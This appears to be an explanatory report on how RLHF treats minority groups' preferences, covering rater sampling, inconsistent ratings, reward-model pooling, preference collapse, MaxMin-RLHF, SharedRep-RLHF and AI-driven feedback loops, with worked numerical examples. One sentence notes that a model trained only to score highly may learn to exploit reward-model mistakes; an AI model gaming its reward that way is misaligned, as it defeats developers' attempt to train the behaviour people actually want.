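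Petrova and colleagues also asked participants to compare the models on particular qualities. On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons were ties, compared with 17% to 20% on communication style, depending on age group. Most conversations were ordinary requests for information, which gave people little to judge safety by, so the ties don't show that groups agree about it. The objectionable answers that Ali and colleagues used gave raters more to disagree about. A developer who relies on feedback from everyday chats could learn a lot about style preferences but miss a difference between groups over safety.

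### What the choice of answers can hide

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that people's values vary widely even on everyday requests. They surveyed 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, with nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 requests and, for each one, chose between a standard answer from a Llama model and three answers that the researchers had selected to express different values. Someone grieving, for instance, might want either a secular reply or one that draws on faith.

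Most of the requests tested one of two contrasts from research on global values: traditional versus secular values, and security versus self-expression. In every country, the average choice was close to the balanced answers, but each combination of values had many people who clearly favoured it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested 21 models, and almost all gave answers in English that leaned towards secular values and self-expression. The models' answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

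The spread among people is probably somewhat exaggerated. Each person saw about 14 requests that tested these contrasts, or seven for each, so two people with the same preferences could easily end up with different averages by chance. But chance wouldn't explain why the models leaned one way while people's choices centred on the middle.

The most important result for the claim about missing groups is that raters with traditional values often had no way to record them. Developers usually generate the answers that raters compare by running a model several times. In sets of four answers generated this way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one emphasised security only 30%. Recruiting more raters with traditional values wouldn't help if all the answers they saw were secular.

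Asking one model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised those figures to 60% and 53%. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, which lets researchers measure how much people disagree, whereas PRISM has only one rater for each prompt.

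### Ratings that change from one day to the next

Some of the disagreement in these datasets may not reflect preferences. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on people's ratings.) In PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of 683 such pairs. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, the scores differed by at least that much in 36% of 673 pairs.

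One PRISM participant gave the same short greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, meaning the person had no real opinion but had to enter something. Another participant gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That person may have thought the reply balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers call this a constructed preference, one that people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant.

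These inconsistencies can affect training. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. For 18.6% of requests, removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful.

The original verdicts may still be right. A person who scores almost everything at 95 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict raters may look more consistent partly because of how the scale works. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve the reward model. They argue that developers should at least find out which ratings are stable before deciding how to combine them.

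Unstable ratings probably don't account for the differences between groups. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic traits and political views predicted little or none of a person's inconsistency. Random errors that are equally common in every group can't create a difference between the groups' averages, although they can hide one. Suppose group B students rate short answers 10 points higher on average than group A students do, and students' settled opinions within each group have a standard deviation of 20. The gap is half a standard deviation. If inconsistency adds an equal amount of variance, the standard deviation of the ratings rises to about 28 and the gap falls to about a third of a standard deviation, so the groups' ratings overlap more than their settled preferences do.

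The problem is harder if groups understand the question differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both could answer consistently, so repeating the question wouldn't reveal the misunderstanding. This could explain some of the gap in emotional awareness that Ali and colleagues measured. If so, the developer needs a clearer question as well as a more representative sample.

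### Whose judgement is the rater giving?

Whether one person can stand in for another depends on what the developer wants from raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles: extension, evidence and authority. In the extension role, a rater applies the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider. In the evidence role, a rater supplies information about a fact or about what a community thinks. In the authority role, raters decide how the model should behave because they represent the public.

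| Role | Who should be in the pool | Could others answer for a missing group? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the developer would | Yes, since the developer isn't asking for the group's views |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge, varied enough to notice different harms | Only if they know what the group knows |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who can judge the community's views well | Yes, if their predictions are accurate |
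| Authority | A random, representative sample | No |

The last column is an inference from Coyne's account. Coyne considers worries about representation "simply misplaced" in the extension role. InstructGPT is an example, because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences. People outside the company may still object to that aim. In the authority role, the raters' right to decide depends on their being representative, so leaving a group out is a problem even if its members would have voted exactly like everyone else.

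Developers often don't make clear whose standard raters should apply. OpenAI told the InstructGPT raters to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but didn't clearly say whether to use the company's standard, the community's or their own. Coyne suggests that instructions like this may partly explain why raters so often disagree, and recommends separating the types of judgement. A developer might, for example, ask experts about facts and a representative sample about contested values.

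### Guessing how common a view is

A developer with a skewed pool of raters could ask them what most people would think, rather than what they think themselves. Homophily makes that question harder to answer. Lee, Karimi and colleagues (2017), in *Homophily and minority size explain perception biases in social networks*, assumed that people estimate how common a trait is from the people they know. They divided the minority's share of a person's contacts by its share of the population, so a value of 1 means the person's impression is accurate.

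Their equations use the same growth model as the earlier example with a 20% minority and a homophily parameter of 0.8. In that network, minority members make up about 9% of the majority's contacts and 54% of the minority's. Dividing these shares by the minority's actual 20% share of the population gives scores of about 0.45 for the majority and 2.7 for the minority. Majority members would think the minority is less than half its real size, while minority members would think their group is more than half of the population.

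In a representative pool, these errors would nearly cancel, and the average guess would be 18%. But if only 5% of the raters came from the minority, as in the best-connected 1% of that network, the average guess would be about 11%. Asking people to estimate others' views would therefore work worst in the pools that most need correcting.

Lee and colleagues compared the theory with a survey of 300 people in the United States, Germany and South Korea, who estimated how common up to ten traits, such as smoking, were among their contacts and in their country. When people's contacts were mostly like themselves, those with the less common trait tended to overestimate how common it was, while the others tended to underestimate it. But sometimes even the majority overestimated very small minorities. Lee and colleagues suggest that random errors push such guesses upwards, because nobody can guess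 below zero. A person who tends to guess high may do so for both their contacts and their country, which weakens the survey as evidence for the theory. The model also leaves out what people learn about other groups from news and polls.

### Predicting another group's reaction

Even a rater who knows how large a group is may not know what its members would say. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues asked Americans whether they found comments on political news videos offensive, and whether supporters of other parties would. They used 2,310 comments and aimed for about 20 raters per comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents.

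Republicans were the worst at predicting the other groups' reactions. Democrats and Independents predicted each other's reactions reasonably well but predicted Republicans' reactions poorly. Yet they agreed with each other more closely about what would offend Republicans than any other two groups agreed about the third. A developer who had only Democratic and Independent raters, and who checked quality by measuring agreement, would have had good reason to trust inaccurate predictions about Republicans.

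A later analysis of the same data, *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024), found that Republicans agreed with one another more when predicting other groups' reactions than when reporting their own. Shared stereotypes could explain this. These studies used political comments in a very polarised country, so people might do better at predicting, for example, which of two recipes an older person would find easier to follow.

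Developers could also use an AI model to simulate the missing raters, but models make similar mistakes. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared real survey answers with answers from simulated people. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% among the simulated ones. The simulated opinions followed politics far too closely, and most of the disagreement within each political group was lost.

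Models can also make groups too similar on average. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports that when four models estimated how people in different societies judge everyday behaviour, the differences between societies were less than half their measured size. A model can make both errors at once. If asked to play group B students, it might have nearly all of them give the same answer, and that answer might still be too close to what group A wants.

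## What happens to minority preferences when ratings are combined in training?

A group can supply its full share of the ratings and still lose influence during training. Some of the loss comes from fitting one reward model to everyone's choices. But training the main model on that reward model's scores can reduce a minority's influence much more than under-sampling does.

### From choices to scores to answers

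Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts scores into predicted choices:

chance of choosing A over B = e^(score of A) / [ e^(score of A) + e^(score of B) ]

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that leads by 1 has about a 73% chance. The developer finds the scores that make people's recorded choices most likely, assuming that one set of scores can explain everyone's choices. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) showed in *MaxMin-RLHF* that when groups disagree, the best fit is an average of their choices, weighted by how many ratings each group supplied.

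The developer then trains the main model to maximise

average score − penalty weight × divergence from the starting model

The divergence is zero if the trained model gives every answer as often as the starting model did, and it grows as the two differ. Developers include this penalty because reward models make mistakes, and a model trained only to score highly may learn to exploit them. The best solution has a simple form:

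chance of giving an answer = (its chance under the starting model × e^(its score / penalty weight)) / (the same product, summed over all answers)

Dividing by a small penalty weight magnifies any difference in score.

### Separating the sampling loss from the training loss

Suppose 80% of people choose answer A over answer B nine times in ten, and the other 20% choose B nine times in ten. If the raters match the population, A wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the comparisons, and the reward model scores A about 1.05 higher than B.

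If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, a model trained with a penalty weight of 1 gives B 26% of the time, which is how often people chose it. Halving the weight squares the odds in favour of A, so B falls to 11%. At a weight of 0.1, the model gives B about once in 35,000 answers.

Now suppose the minority makes up only 10% of the raters, a representation ratio of 0.5. A then wins 82% of the comparisons.

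| Penalty weight | How often the model gives B if the minority is 20% of raters | If the minority is 10% of raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.003% | 0.00003% |

At a weight of 1, the whole loss comes from sampling. At 0.5, training alone reduces B from 26% to 11%, and under-sampling then more than halves what is left. Correcting the sample, for instance by reweighting it, would bring B back only to 11%. At 0.1, correcting the sample would make almost no practical difference, because B is nearly zero either way.

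These figures assume that training finds the best solution. Developers often stop earlier, which keeps the model closer to where it started. Real answers can also mention both A and B, which the example doesn't allow.

### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for cases where training virtually eliminates a minority's preferences. In its simplest example, 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. With no penalty, a model maximises its score by giving the majority's answer every time.

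They mostly blame the starting model. In the example above, suppose the starting model gave A 90% of the time. Even with a penalty weight of 1 and a representative sample, the trained model would give B only about 4% of the time. If the starting model instead gave B 90% of the time, the trained model would give B 76% of the time. An uneven start can therefore also help a minority. But if a community's writing is scarce in the web text, the starting model may be less likely to produce the answers that community prefers, and the penalty would help preserve that disadvantage.

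Xiao and colleagues' remedy is to replace the usual penalty with a matching regulariser, a term that rewards the model for spreading its answers out. The model maximises the average of

score − log(chance of giving the answer)

The best solution gives each answer with probability proportional to e^(its score), regardless of the starting model. In the example, it would give B 26% of the time. If the minority were under-sampled, it would give B 18% of the time, because the method matches the reward model rather than the population.

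The first version didn't work well on real text. Almost all possible strings of words are nonsense, and the matching term pushed the model to spread its answers among them. One small model, OPT-1.3B, stopped producing natural sentences. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the term only to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model, and kept the ordinary penalty for the rest. This conditional version reduced their measure of the mismatch between the model and the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

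Their evidence that collapse happens in practice is less convincing. They generated pairs of answers and found that the starting model usually assigned one a far higher probability than the other. They suspect this is partly due to length, since every extra word makes an exact text less probable. If so, the imbalance is weak evidence about opinions, because a model that rarely produces a given paragraph may often express the same view in other words.

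Matching is also the wrong goal for many questions. If 26% of raters pick a false answer about a drug dose, the model shouldn't give that answer to 26% of users. Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend matching only for questions with no single correct answer.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues wanted a single model that would serve every group acceptably. They first showed how badly one reward model can fit a minority, by using GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different tastes and varying each group's share.

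| Majority raters per minority rater | Reward model's accuracy for the majority | For the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 | 72% | 42% |

Most of the damage occurred once one group outnumbered the other two to one. Accuracy below 50% means the reward model usually gave the higher score to the answer the minority had rejected. In this experiment, even a minority making up a third of the raters was outvoted, so proportional sampling wouldn't have protected it.

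They also proved that a single reward model must serve a distinctive group worse than training on that group's own preferences would. The minimum gap is proportional to how distinctive the group is and to one minus its share of the ratings, so halving that share from 20% to 10% raises the minimum by only an eighth. The theorem is therefore better evidence that pooling ratings hurts distinctive groups than that under-sampling them makes the harm much worse.

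Their alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, has two stages:

1. The developer trains several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. The developer then retrains each reward model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats the process until the groups settle.
2. In each round of training the main model, the developer finds the group whose reward model gives the lowest average score, and trains the main model to raise that score.

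In one test with the small model GPT-2, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long-winded reviews, while MaxMin produced positive, short ones. This was a favourable case, because a review can easily be both. When groups want opposite things, as with A and B above, helping one necessarily hurts the other.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the larger model Tulu2-7B with three pairs of simulated groups. Among the minority, MaxMin's win rate was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than that of ordinary training with ten majority raters for each minority rater. But they describe MaxMin's raters as evenly split between the groups, and compared with ordinary training on an even split, the gain was only 2 to 8 points, which could be chance with 50 test requests. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a rival method, says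 MaxMin can be unstable because it balances competing goals, and can take a lot of computation because it needs several reward models.

### Why a small minority needs other people's ratings

An even split avoids MaxMin's main weakness, which is that it learns each group's preferences only from that group's ratings. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. MaxMin served the minority worse as its share shrank, and the minority approached parity with the majority only when its share was about 20%. MaxMin still optimized for the worst-off group, but with a poor estimate of that group's preferences.

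Under-sampling is therefore a problem even for a developer who intends to protect minorities. In the growth model from Karimi and colleagues, a group that made up 20% of the population made up about 5% of the best-connected 1%. Recruiting raters from that 1% would reduce the group's share from the lower edge of MaxMin's workable range to well below it.

The 20% figure comes from one simulated task with a small model, so it isn't a general threshold. In Mukherjee and colleagues' theory, the error is related to the number of ratings a group supplies, not its share of the total. The error bound is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so a group needs four times as many ratings to halve it. A 5% minority could therefore be well served in a dataset of a million ratings but badly served in one of a thousand.

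SharedRep-RLHF, a proposed fix, uses everyone's ratings to learn features that matter to several groups, such as whether an answer is correct or concise. It then uses each group's own ratings to learn how much weight that group puts on each feature. Learning a small group's weights takes far fewer ratings than training a complete, separate reward model for that group.

The researchers tested it on film reviews and school mathematics problems. In the mathematics task, the majority wanted brief answers, the minority wanted step-by-step explanations, and both cared about correctness. The table shows the minority's average score on a scale from 0 to 1.

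| Minority share | Film reviews: MaxMin | Film reviews: SharedRep | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Training on the true preferences would have given 0.81 for film reviews and 0.42 for mathematics, and neither method came close to those scores. SharedRep helped most when the minority was very small. In mathematics it did worse than MaxMin once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because the shared features fitted the minority's taste imperfectly and the group now had enough ratings to do without them. MaxMin's mathematics scores were inconsistent, with a better result at 1% than at 5%, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

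### What anonymous ratings can't reveal

All these group-based methods need some information about who gave each rating. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, proved that without it, no method can reliably learn which answer has the highest average score across a mixed population, however many ratings it has.

Suppose that in one town, 80% of people mildly prefer A and choose it seven times in ten, while 20% strongly prefer B and choose it 99 times in 100. A wins 56% of the comparisons. In another town, everyone is nearly indifferent and chooses A 56% of the time. The anonymous records from the two towns look the same. But if each person's Bradley-Terry scores measure how strongly they feel, B has the higher average score in the first town and A does in the second.

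Training on the pooled ratings favors A in both towns. *MixDPO* (2026) points out that common but weak preferences can outweigh rare but strong ones. A minority can lose even when its members care so much more than the majority that giving them their way would raise average satisfaction.

Developers may not need to know people's race, age or politics to detect this. If everyone in the two towns compared A and B twice, and each choice were independent, about 66% of people in the first town would give the same answer both times, compared with 51% in the second. Shirali and colleagues use this kind of information to approximately correct the training objective, and their method needs only pairs of ratings from the same person.

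An exact solution is much more demanding. One training objective reaches the right answer when every type of user has rated every comparison, but it uses only the comparisons on which all the types agree. There is a proof that, for methods that skip the reward model and train directly on people's choices, no objective can use the other comparisons and still reach the right answer. A developer can use those comparisons by training separate reward models, but this costs more.

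Shirali and colleagues also showed that the winner can depend on which other answers raters see. Pooled training effectively ranks an answer by how often it beats a randomly drawn alternative. In one example, two equally large groups favour different answers, and a third answer is a compromise. When the compromise rises from 2% to 4% of the alternatives, the top answer switches from one group's favourite to the other's, although nobody's preferences have changed. A developer could therefore shift influence between groups by changing how it generates answers, without changing who rates them.

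Many datasets don't identify who gave each rating. Gowaikar, Mushkani and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Efficiency to Equity* that these include widely used collections such as Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and OpenAI's WebGPT data. Outside researchers therefore can't use these datasets to check whether a reward model fits some people much better than others.

### Which groups do trained models match?

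Direct evidence from finished models is more limited than the theory. According to Xiao and colleagues, a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues found that language models often assign more than 99% of their probability to the most common opinion. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, the same study compared models' opinions with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States and found substantial mismatches and a lean towards certain groups. These findings are consistent with preference collapse, but web text or the developers' instructions could also have produced them.

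Ali and colleagues trained small models that differed modestly depending on whose ratings the models learned from. But each model learned from only one group's ratings, so the experiment doesn't show what a minority loses when a developer pools everyone's ratings.

In *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, Berber and Oğuztüzün tested the effect of combining preferences on a simulated population of 5,000 people, with ages, incomes, education levels and personalities based on American data. They collected each simulated person's preferences between answers about ten everyday problems and trained Llama-3-8B on all 50,000 preferences together. They then measured how much closer the model's answers came to what each person had chosen. The improvement was greater for more educated people, while age and income made no clear difference.

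The education effect was tiny, with a coefficient of 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1, and was detectable only because the sample was so large. The type of problem mattered far more, with answers about money and work improving by 0.075 more than answers about relationships. Llama-3-8B also both produced the answers and judged whom they suited. Since simulated people often fail to reproduce real disagreement, this test can't rule out larger effects among real groups.

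A smaller simulation found much larger gaps. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated three groups of 20 raters, who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model trained on everyone's ratings predicted one group's choices 56% of the time and the other two groups' 40% and 41% of the time. Separate reward models for each group raised these figures to between 64% and 73%. The paper calls the best-served group the majority, but the groups were the same size, so size can't explain the gap. The pooled model was also right only 47% of the time overall, worse than guessing, which suggests it was simply a poor model.

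None of these experiments compares a widely used model before and after training on ratings from real, identified groups. That comparison would show how much influence a minority loses in practice when ratings are pooled.

### When one answer must serve everyone

The case for following the majority is strongest when everyone has to share one answer. A company may need one default answer length, or one rule about which dangerous requests to refuse. For the original example, the next table shows how often people would get their preferred answer under each of four policies.

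| Policy | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give A | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| Match the pooled choices (B 26% of the time) | 69% | 31% | 62% |
| Help the worse-off group (B half the time) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Give A to the majority and B to the minority | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If 89% of people prefer option A and the rest prefer B, always giving A satisfies more people than any other policy that treats everyone alike. Matching, which gives each option as often as people prefer it, looks fairer to the minority, but it often gives B to people who wanted A and A to people who wanted B. A policy that does the most for the worse-off group would give A and B equally often, even if only 1% of people preferred B, and would satisfy 50% of people overall.

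Shirali and colleagues give a more principled argument for averaging. Ratings reveal only the differences between a group's scores, so adding 5 to all of the minority's scores wouldn't change any predicted choice. But it would make the majority look worse off, so MaxMin would then favour A. They prove that, under mild assumptions, only a weighted average of the groups' scores avoids this problem, and that unequal weights for different people would need a strong justification. This supports averaging people's scores, which, as in the two towns example, isn't quite the same as counting their votes.

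Researchers disagree about how close pooled training comes to the best average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies the worst case using a measure called distortion, which is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit people actually get. If people choose the best possible answer over a worthless one nine times in ten, the paper's formula implies that any method with one comparison per person can have a distortion of about 1.37, a loss of about a quarter of the achievable benefit. Standard RLHF has worse guarantees, and its distortion can grow exponentially as people's choices become more consistent. Nash learning, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote, has the best worst-case guarantee.

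*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues that shares an author with the first, is more favourable to RLHF. It analyses a version that limits how extreme the reward model's scores can be, and its subtitle calls RLHF "a Decent Utilitarian Aligner". Neither result guarantees that a minority will do well, since a small group can do badly even when the average is high.

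The last policy in the table is better for both groups, which is the main reason not to give everyone the majority answer when people can have different ones. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that aggregation fails people on several dimensions at once, such as formality, detail and style. If 20% of people are in the minority on each of three unrelated dimensions, about half of all people are in the minority on at least one, so majority answers fail more than a few unusual users.

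Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested a compromise in which the answer depends on the groups a user belongs to. They used real people's ratings of four coffees but allowed the system only one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 when Nash learning gave everyone the same mix. The method requires knowing a user's groups both during training and when answering, and it works best when those groups help predict what the user wants. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), developers had not yet applied such pluralistic methods to broadly available models.

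Personalisation is less attractive for facts and safety. If raters are all judging whether the same claim is true, much of their disagreement is error, and pooling their ratings helps cancel it out. A user who belongs to a group that mostly believes a false claim still needs the true answer.

Even where a majority answer is appropriate, a skewed sample can produce the wrong one. In the 80/20 example, A wins whether the minority is 20% or 10% of the raters. But suppose a 40% minority chooses B nine times in ten, while the majority chooses A only six times in ten. In a representative sample, B wins with 60% of the choices. If the minority makes up only 15% of the raters, A wins with about 53%, and everyone gets the answer that most of the population's choices would have gone against.

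## Does the skew grow from one model generation to the next?

An AI model's answers can influence the data for later models, because people learn from them, publish them online and use AI models in place of human raters. A skew towards the majority could reach later models by any of these routes, but it won't necessarily grow. In the most relevant theory, an AI that everyone relies on equally increases the majority's influence only if its training data are more skewed than people's existing discussions. In experiments, the outcome depends on how much human data the developer keeps and how the model generates the rest.

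### A population that learns from its own AI

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, analysed a population of two groups whose members are all trying to estimate the same fact. Each person starts with one estimate. The errors are independent, and neither group is better informed than the other. People then keep revising their estimates, using those of the people they listen to and the output of an AI trained on everyone's estimates. Two rules describe each step:

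person's next estimate = (1 − reliance) × average estimate of the people they listen to + reliance × the AI's output

AI's next output = updating parameter × its last output + (1 − updating parameter) × weighted average of people's current estimates

The majority's training weight is its share of the weights in that last average. This weight could exceed the majority's share of the population because the majority writes more or is more visible online, and a developer could deliberately lower it. When the updating parameter is low, the AI updates quickly because its output depends mostly on what people currently believe.

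Suppose the school's 800 group A students and 200 group B students estimate how many minutes it takes to walk to a museum. Group A's guesses average 30 and group B's average 40. If all the guesses are equally reliable, the best estimate is the simple average of everyone's guesses, which is 32.

Now suppose the segregation ratio is 5, meaning that two students in the same group are five times as likely to be linked as two students in different groups. Group A then makes up about 95% of the people a group A student listens to and 44% of the people a group B student listens to. After one round of discussion, group A's average is 30.5 and group B's, which has moved much further, is 35.6. Without an AI, everyone eventually settles on about 31.

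That final estimate gives group A's original guesses a weight of about 90%. The general formula is

majority's influence without AI = (hπ² + π) / (hπ² + h + 2π)

where h is the segregation ratio and π is the size of the majority divided by the size of the minority. Here h is 5 and π is 4, which gives 84/93, or 90.3%. Group B makes up 20% of the school but has less than 10% of the influence.

### Adding the AI

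Suppose both groups now give the AI's output a weight of 0.2, and the updating parameter is 0.5. Acemoglu and colleagues derived an exact formula for the long-run result, and with these settings it simplifies to

majority's influence with AI = 0.59 × 90.3% + 0.41 × majority's training weight

The table applies this formula to several training weights.

| Majority's training weight | Majority's long-run influence | Final estimate (minutes) |
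|---|---|---|
| No AI | 90.3% | 31.0 |
| 65% | 80.0% | 32.0 |
| 80% | 86.1% | 31.4 |
| 90.3% | 90.3% | 31.0 |
| 95% | 92.2% | 30.8 |

The break-even training weight equals the majority's existing influence, because the resulting influence is an average of the two. If group A supplied 85% of the training data, group B would have a representation ratio of 0.75, but the AI would still increase group B's influence compared with having no AI. Under-representation in the data reduces the minority's influence only when it exceeds the minority's existing under-representation in people's conversations.

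The skew can't grow without limit either. An average lies between the two numbers that go into it, so a training weight of 95% can't push the majority's influence above 95%, however long the process runs. But Acemoglu and colleagues keep the training weight fixed. If group B students wrote less each year because the AI suited them badly, the weight would rise, and the analysis wouldn't capture that.

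The simple average also requires both groups to rely on the AI equally. If only group B used it, with the same reliance of 0.2, even a proportional training weight of 80% would raise group A's influence slightly, to 90.6%. This is because group B students would replace some of what they hear from their contacts, 44% of whom are in group A, with output from an AI whose training data are 80% from group A.

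When the training data are skewed enough, the AI does harm at every level of segregation. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that, if both groups rely on the AI equally, this happens once the majority's training weight exceeds π² / (π² + 1), where π is the ratio of majority to minority size. For an 80/20 population, the threshold is 94.1%. Segregation alone can never push the majority's influence past this threshold, so an AI with a higher training weight always increases that influence. Above the threshold, more segregation also always makes the final estimate worse.

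When the majority's training weight is between 90.3% and 94.1%, the effect depends on the network. A weight of 92% does harm in the school above. It would help a little at a segregation ratio of 20, where the majority would already have 93.1% of the influence without AI.

### Giving the minority extra weight

A developer might try to correct the skew by giving the minority more than its share of the training weight. With equal reliance, the school's ideal training weight for group A is about 65%, which brings the group's influence down to exactly 80%. Any weight between about 40% and 90% brings the final estimate closer to the simple average of everyone's guesses than it would be without the AI, and weights outside that range push it further away.

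The right correction also depends on how segregated the network is. The next table uses the same reliance and updating parameter and gives group A a training weight of 45%, so group B supplies more than half of the data.

| Segregation ratio | Majority's influence without AI | With AI | Distance from 80%, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 84% | 72% | 4 points, then 8 |
| 5 | 90% | 72% | 10 points, then 8 |
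| 100 | 94% | 51% | 14 points, then 29 |

When the groups mix well, there is little to correct, so the minority's extra training weight overcorrects. At a ratio of 5, the extra weight helps slightly. When the groups rarely talk to each other, the AI becomes the main channel between them, so the way its training data is weighted largely determines the result. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that the extra weight harms, then helps, then harms again as the groups mix less, whenever the minority has more than half of the training weight and people's reliance on the AI is low enough.

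Proportional training weights avoid this problem if reliance is equal. The majority's new influence then lies between 80% and its existing influence, so it's closer to proportional whenever the segregation ratio is above 1. A developer who doesn't know how segregated a population is might therefore do better to aim for proportional data than to guess at a larger correction.

### Does faster updating make things worse?

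Developers rarely know exactly how segregated people are or how much each group relies on AI, so Acemoglu and colleagues looked for training weights that would improve the final estimate across a range of segregation ratios and for every combination of reliance. They proved that a range of such weights exists if the AI updates more slowly than a certain threshold, but not if it updates faster. The threshold is an updating parameter of at least 0.5.

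The theorem assumes strong segregation. For an 80/20 population, the range of segregation ratios must start above 8 and extend beyond 80, so the school with a ratio of 5 falls outside it. Acemoglu and colleagues say that these bounds simplify the proof and aren't strictly necessary. The test is also very demanding, because one of the hardest cases in the proof has a majority that relies almost entirely on the AI and a minority that almost ignores it. It's hard to tell which side of the threshold real companies are on, because a step in the theory doesn't correspond to a month or a model release.

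Slower updating isn't better in every case. In the school, slowing the AI's updating by raising the parameter from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers group A's influence from 87% to 83% if its training weight is 80%, but raises it from 92% to 94% if its training weight is 95%. A slower AI retains more of what it learned from people's original estimates, so the mix of people in the training data matters more.

Acemoglu and colleagues favour several specialised AIs over one general one. They considered two topics, and each group had first-hand information about only one. Local AIs, each trained on the group that knew about its topic, reduced the error on both. Replacing them with a single AI that used the same training weights for both topics increased the error on at least one. The set-up partly guarantees this result, because people who know nothing about a topic start with an estimate of zero, and moving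 them towards the informed group always counts as an improvement.

### Estimating a fact is different from having a preference

All these results concern a fact with a true value, so we can say that one group has too much influence on the answer. Preferences about AI answers have no true value. If group B students like short answers, they aren't making an error that discussion with group A could correct. In the theory, everyone also ends up with the same belief, which for preferences would mean that group B had lost its distinct taste.

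Even for facts, the effect may be small. If the errors in individual guesses are independent and have a standard deviation of ten minutes, the averages of 800 and 200 students will usually differ by less than a minute, so the weight each group gets hardly matters. The ten-minute gap in the example would need a systematic cause, such as group B students living in a hillier part of town. But then the simple average of everyone's guesses might not be the best estimate either.

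The theory is more relevant to tastes that people pick up from one another and from AI models. If students gradually come to like the style of answer they see most, a similar average of social influence and training weight might apply. Acemoglu and colleagues have no data on this but suggest future experiments with different training weights.

### Model collapse

A model can also affect later models more directly, because developers can train them on text it wrote. If developers keep doing this, each model tends to be worse than the last and to lose the rarer kinds of material, which researchers call model collapse.

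Chance alone can cause some of the loss. Suppose 1% of a model's answers to a question express a small community's view, and a developer trains the next model on 100 of those answers. There's a 37% chance that none of the 100 will express the view, in which case the next model can't learn it from them. Luck can also raise the community's share, so chance doesn't favour the majority on average. But a share that reaches zero stays there, so a small group is in more danger than a large one. With 10,000 answers, the chance of losing the view in one generation would be almost zero.

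The minority's share of answers falls systematically if each model exaggerates the majority's share in its training data. In the earlier example of preference collapse within one training run, a penalty weight of 0.5 squared the odds in favour of the majority's answer. In the next table, 20% of the answers in the starting data suit the minority, and each generation squares the odds again. In the last column, half of each later model's training data consists of the original human answers.

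| Generation | Minority's share of the model's answers, training only on the last model's answers | With half original data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.0015% | 1.5% |

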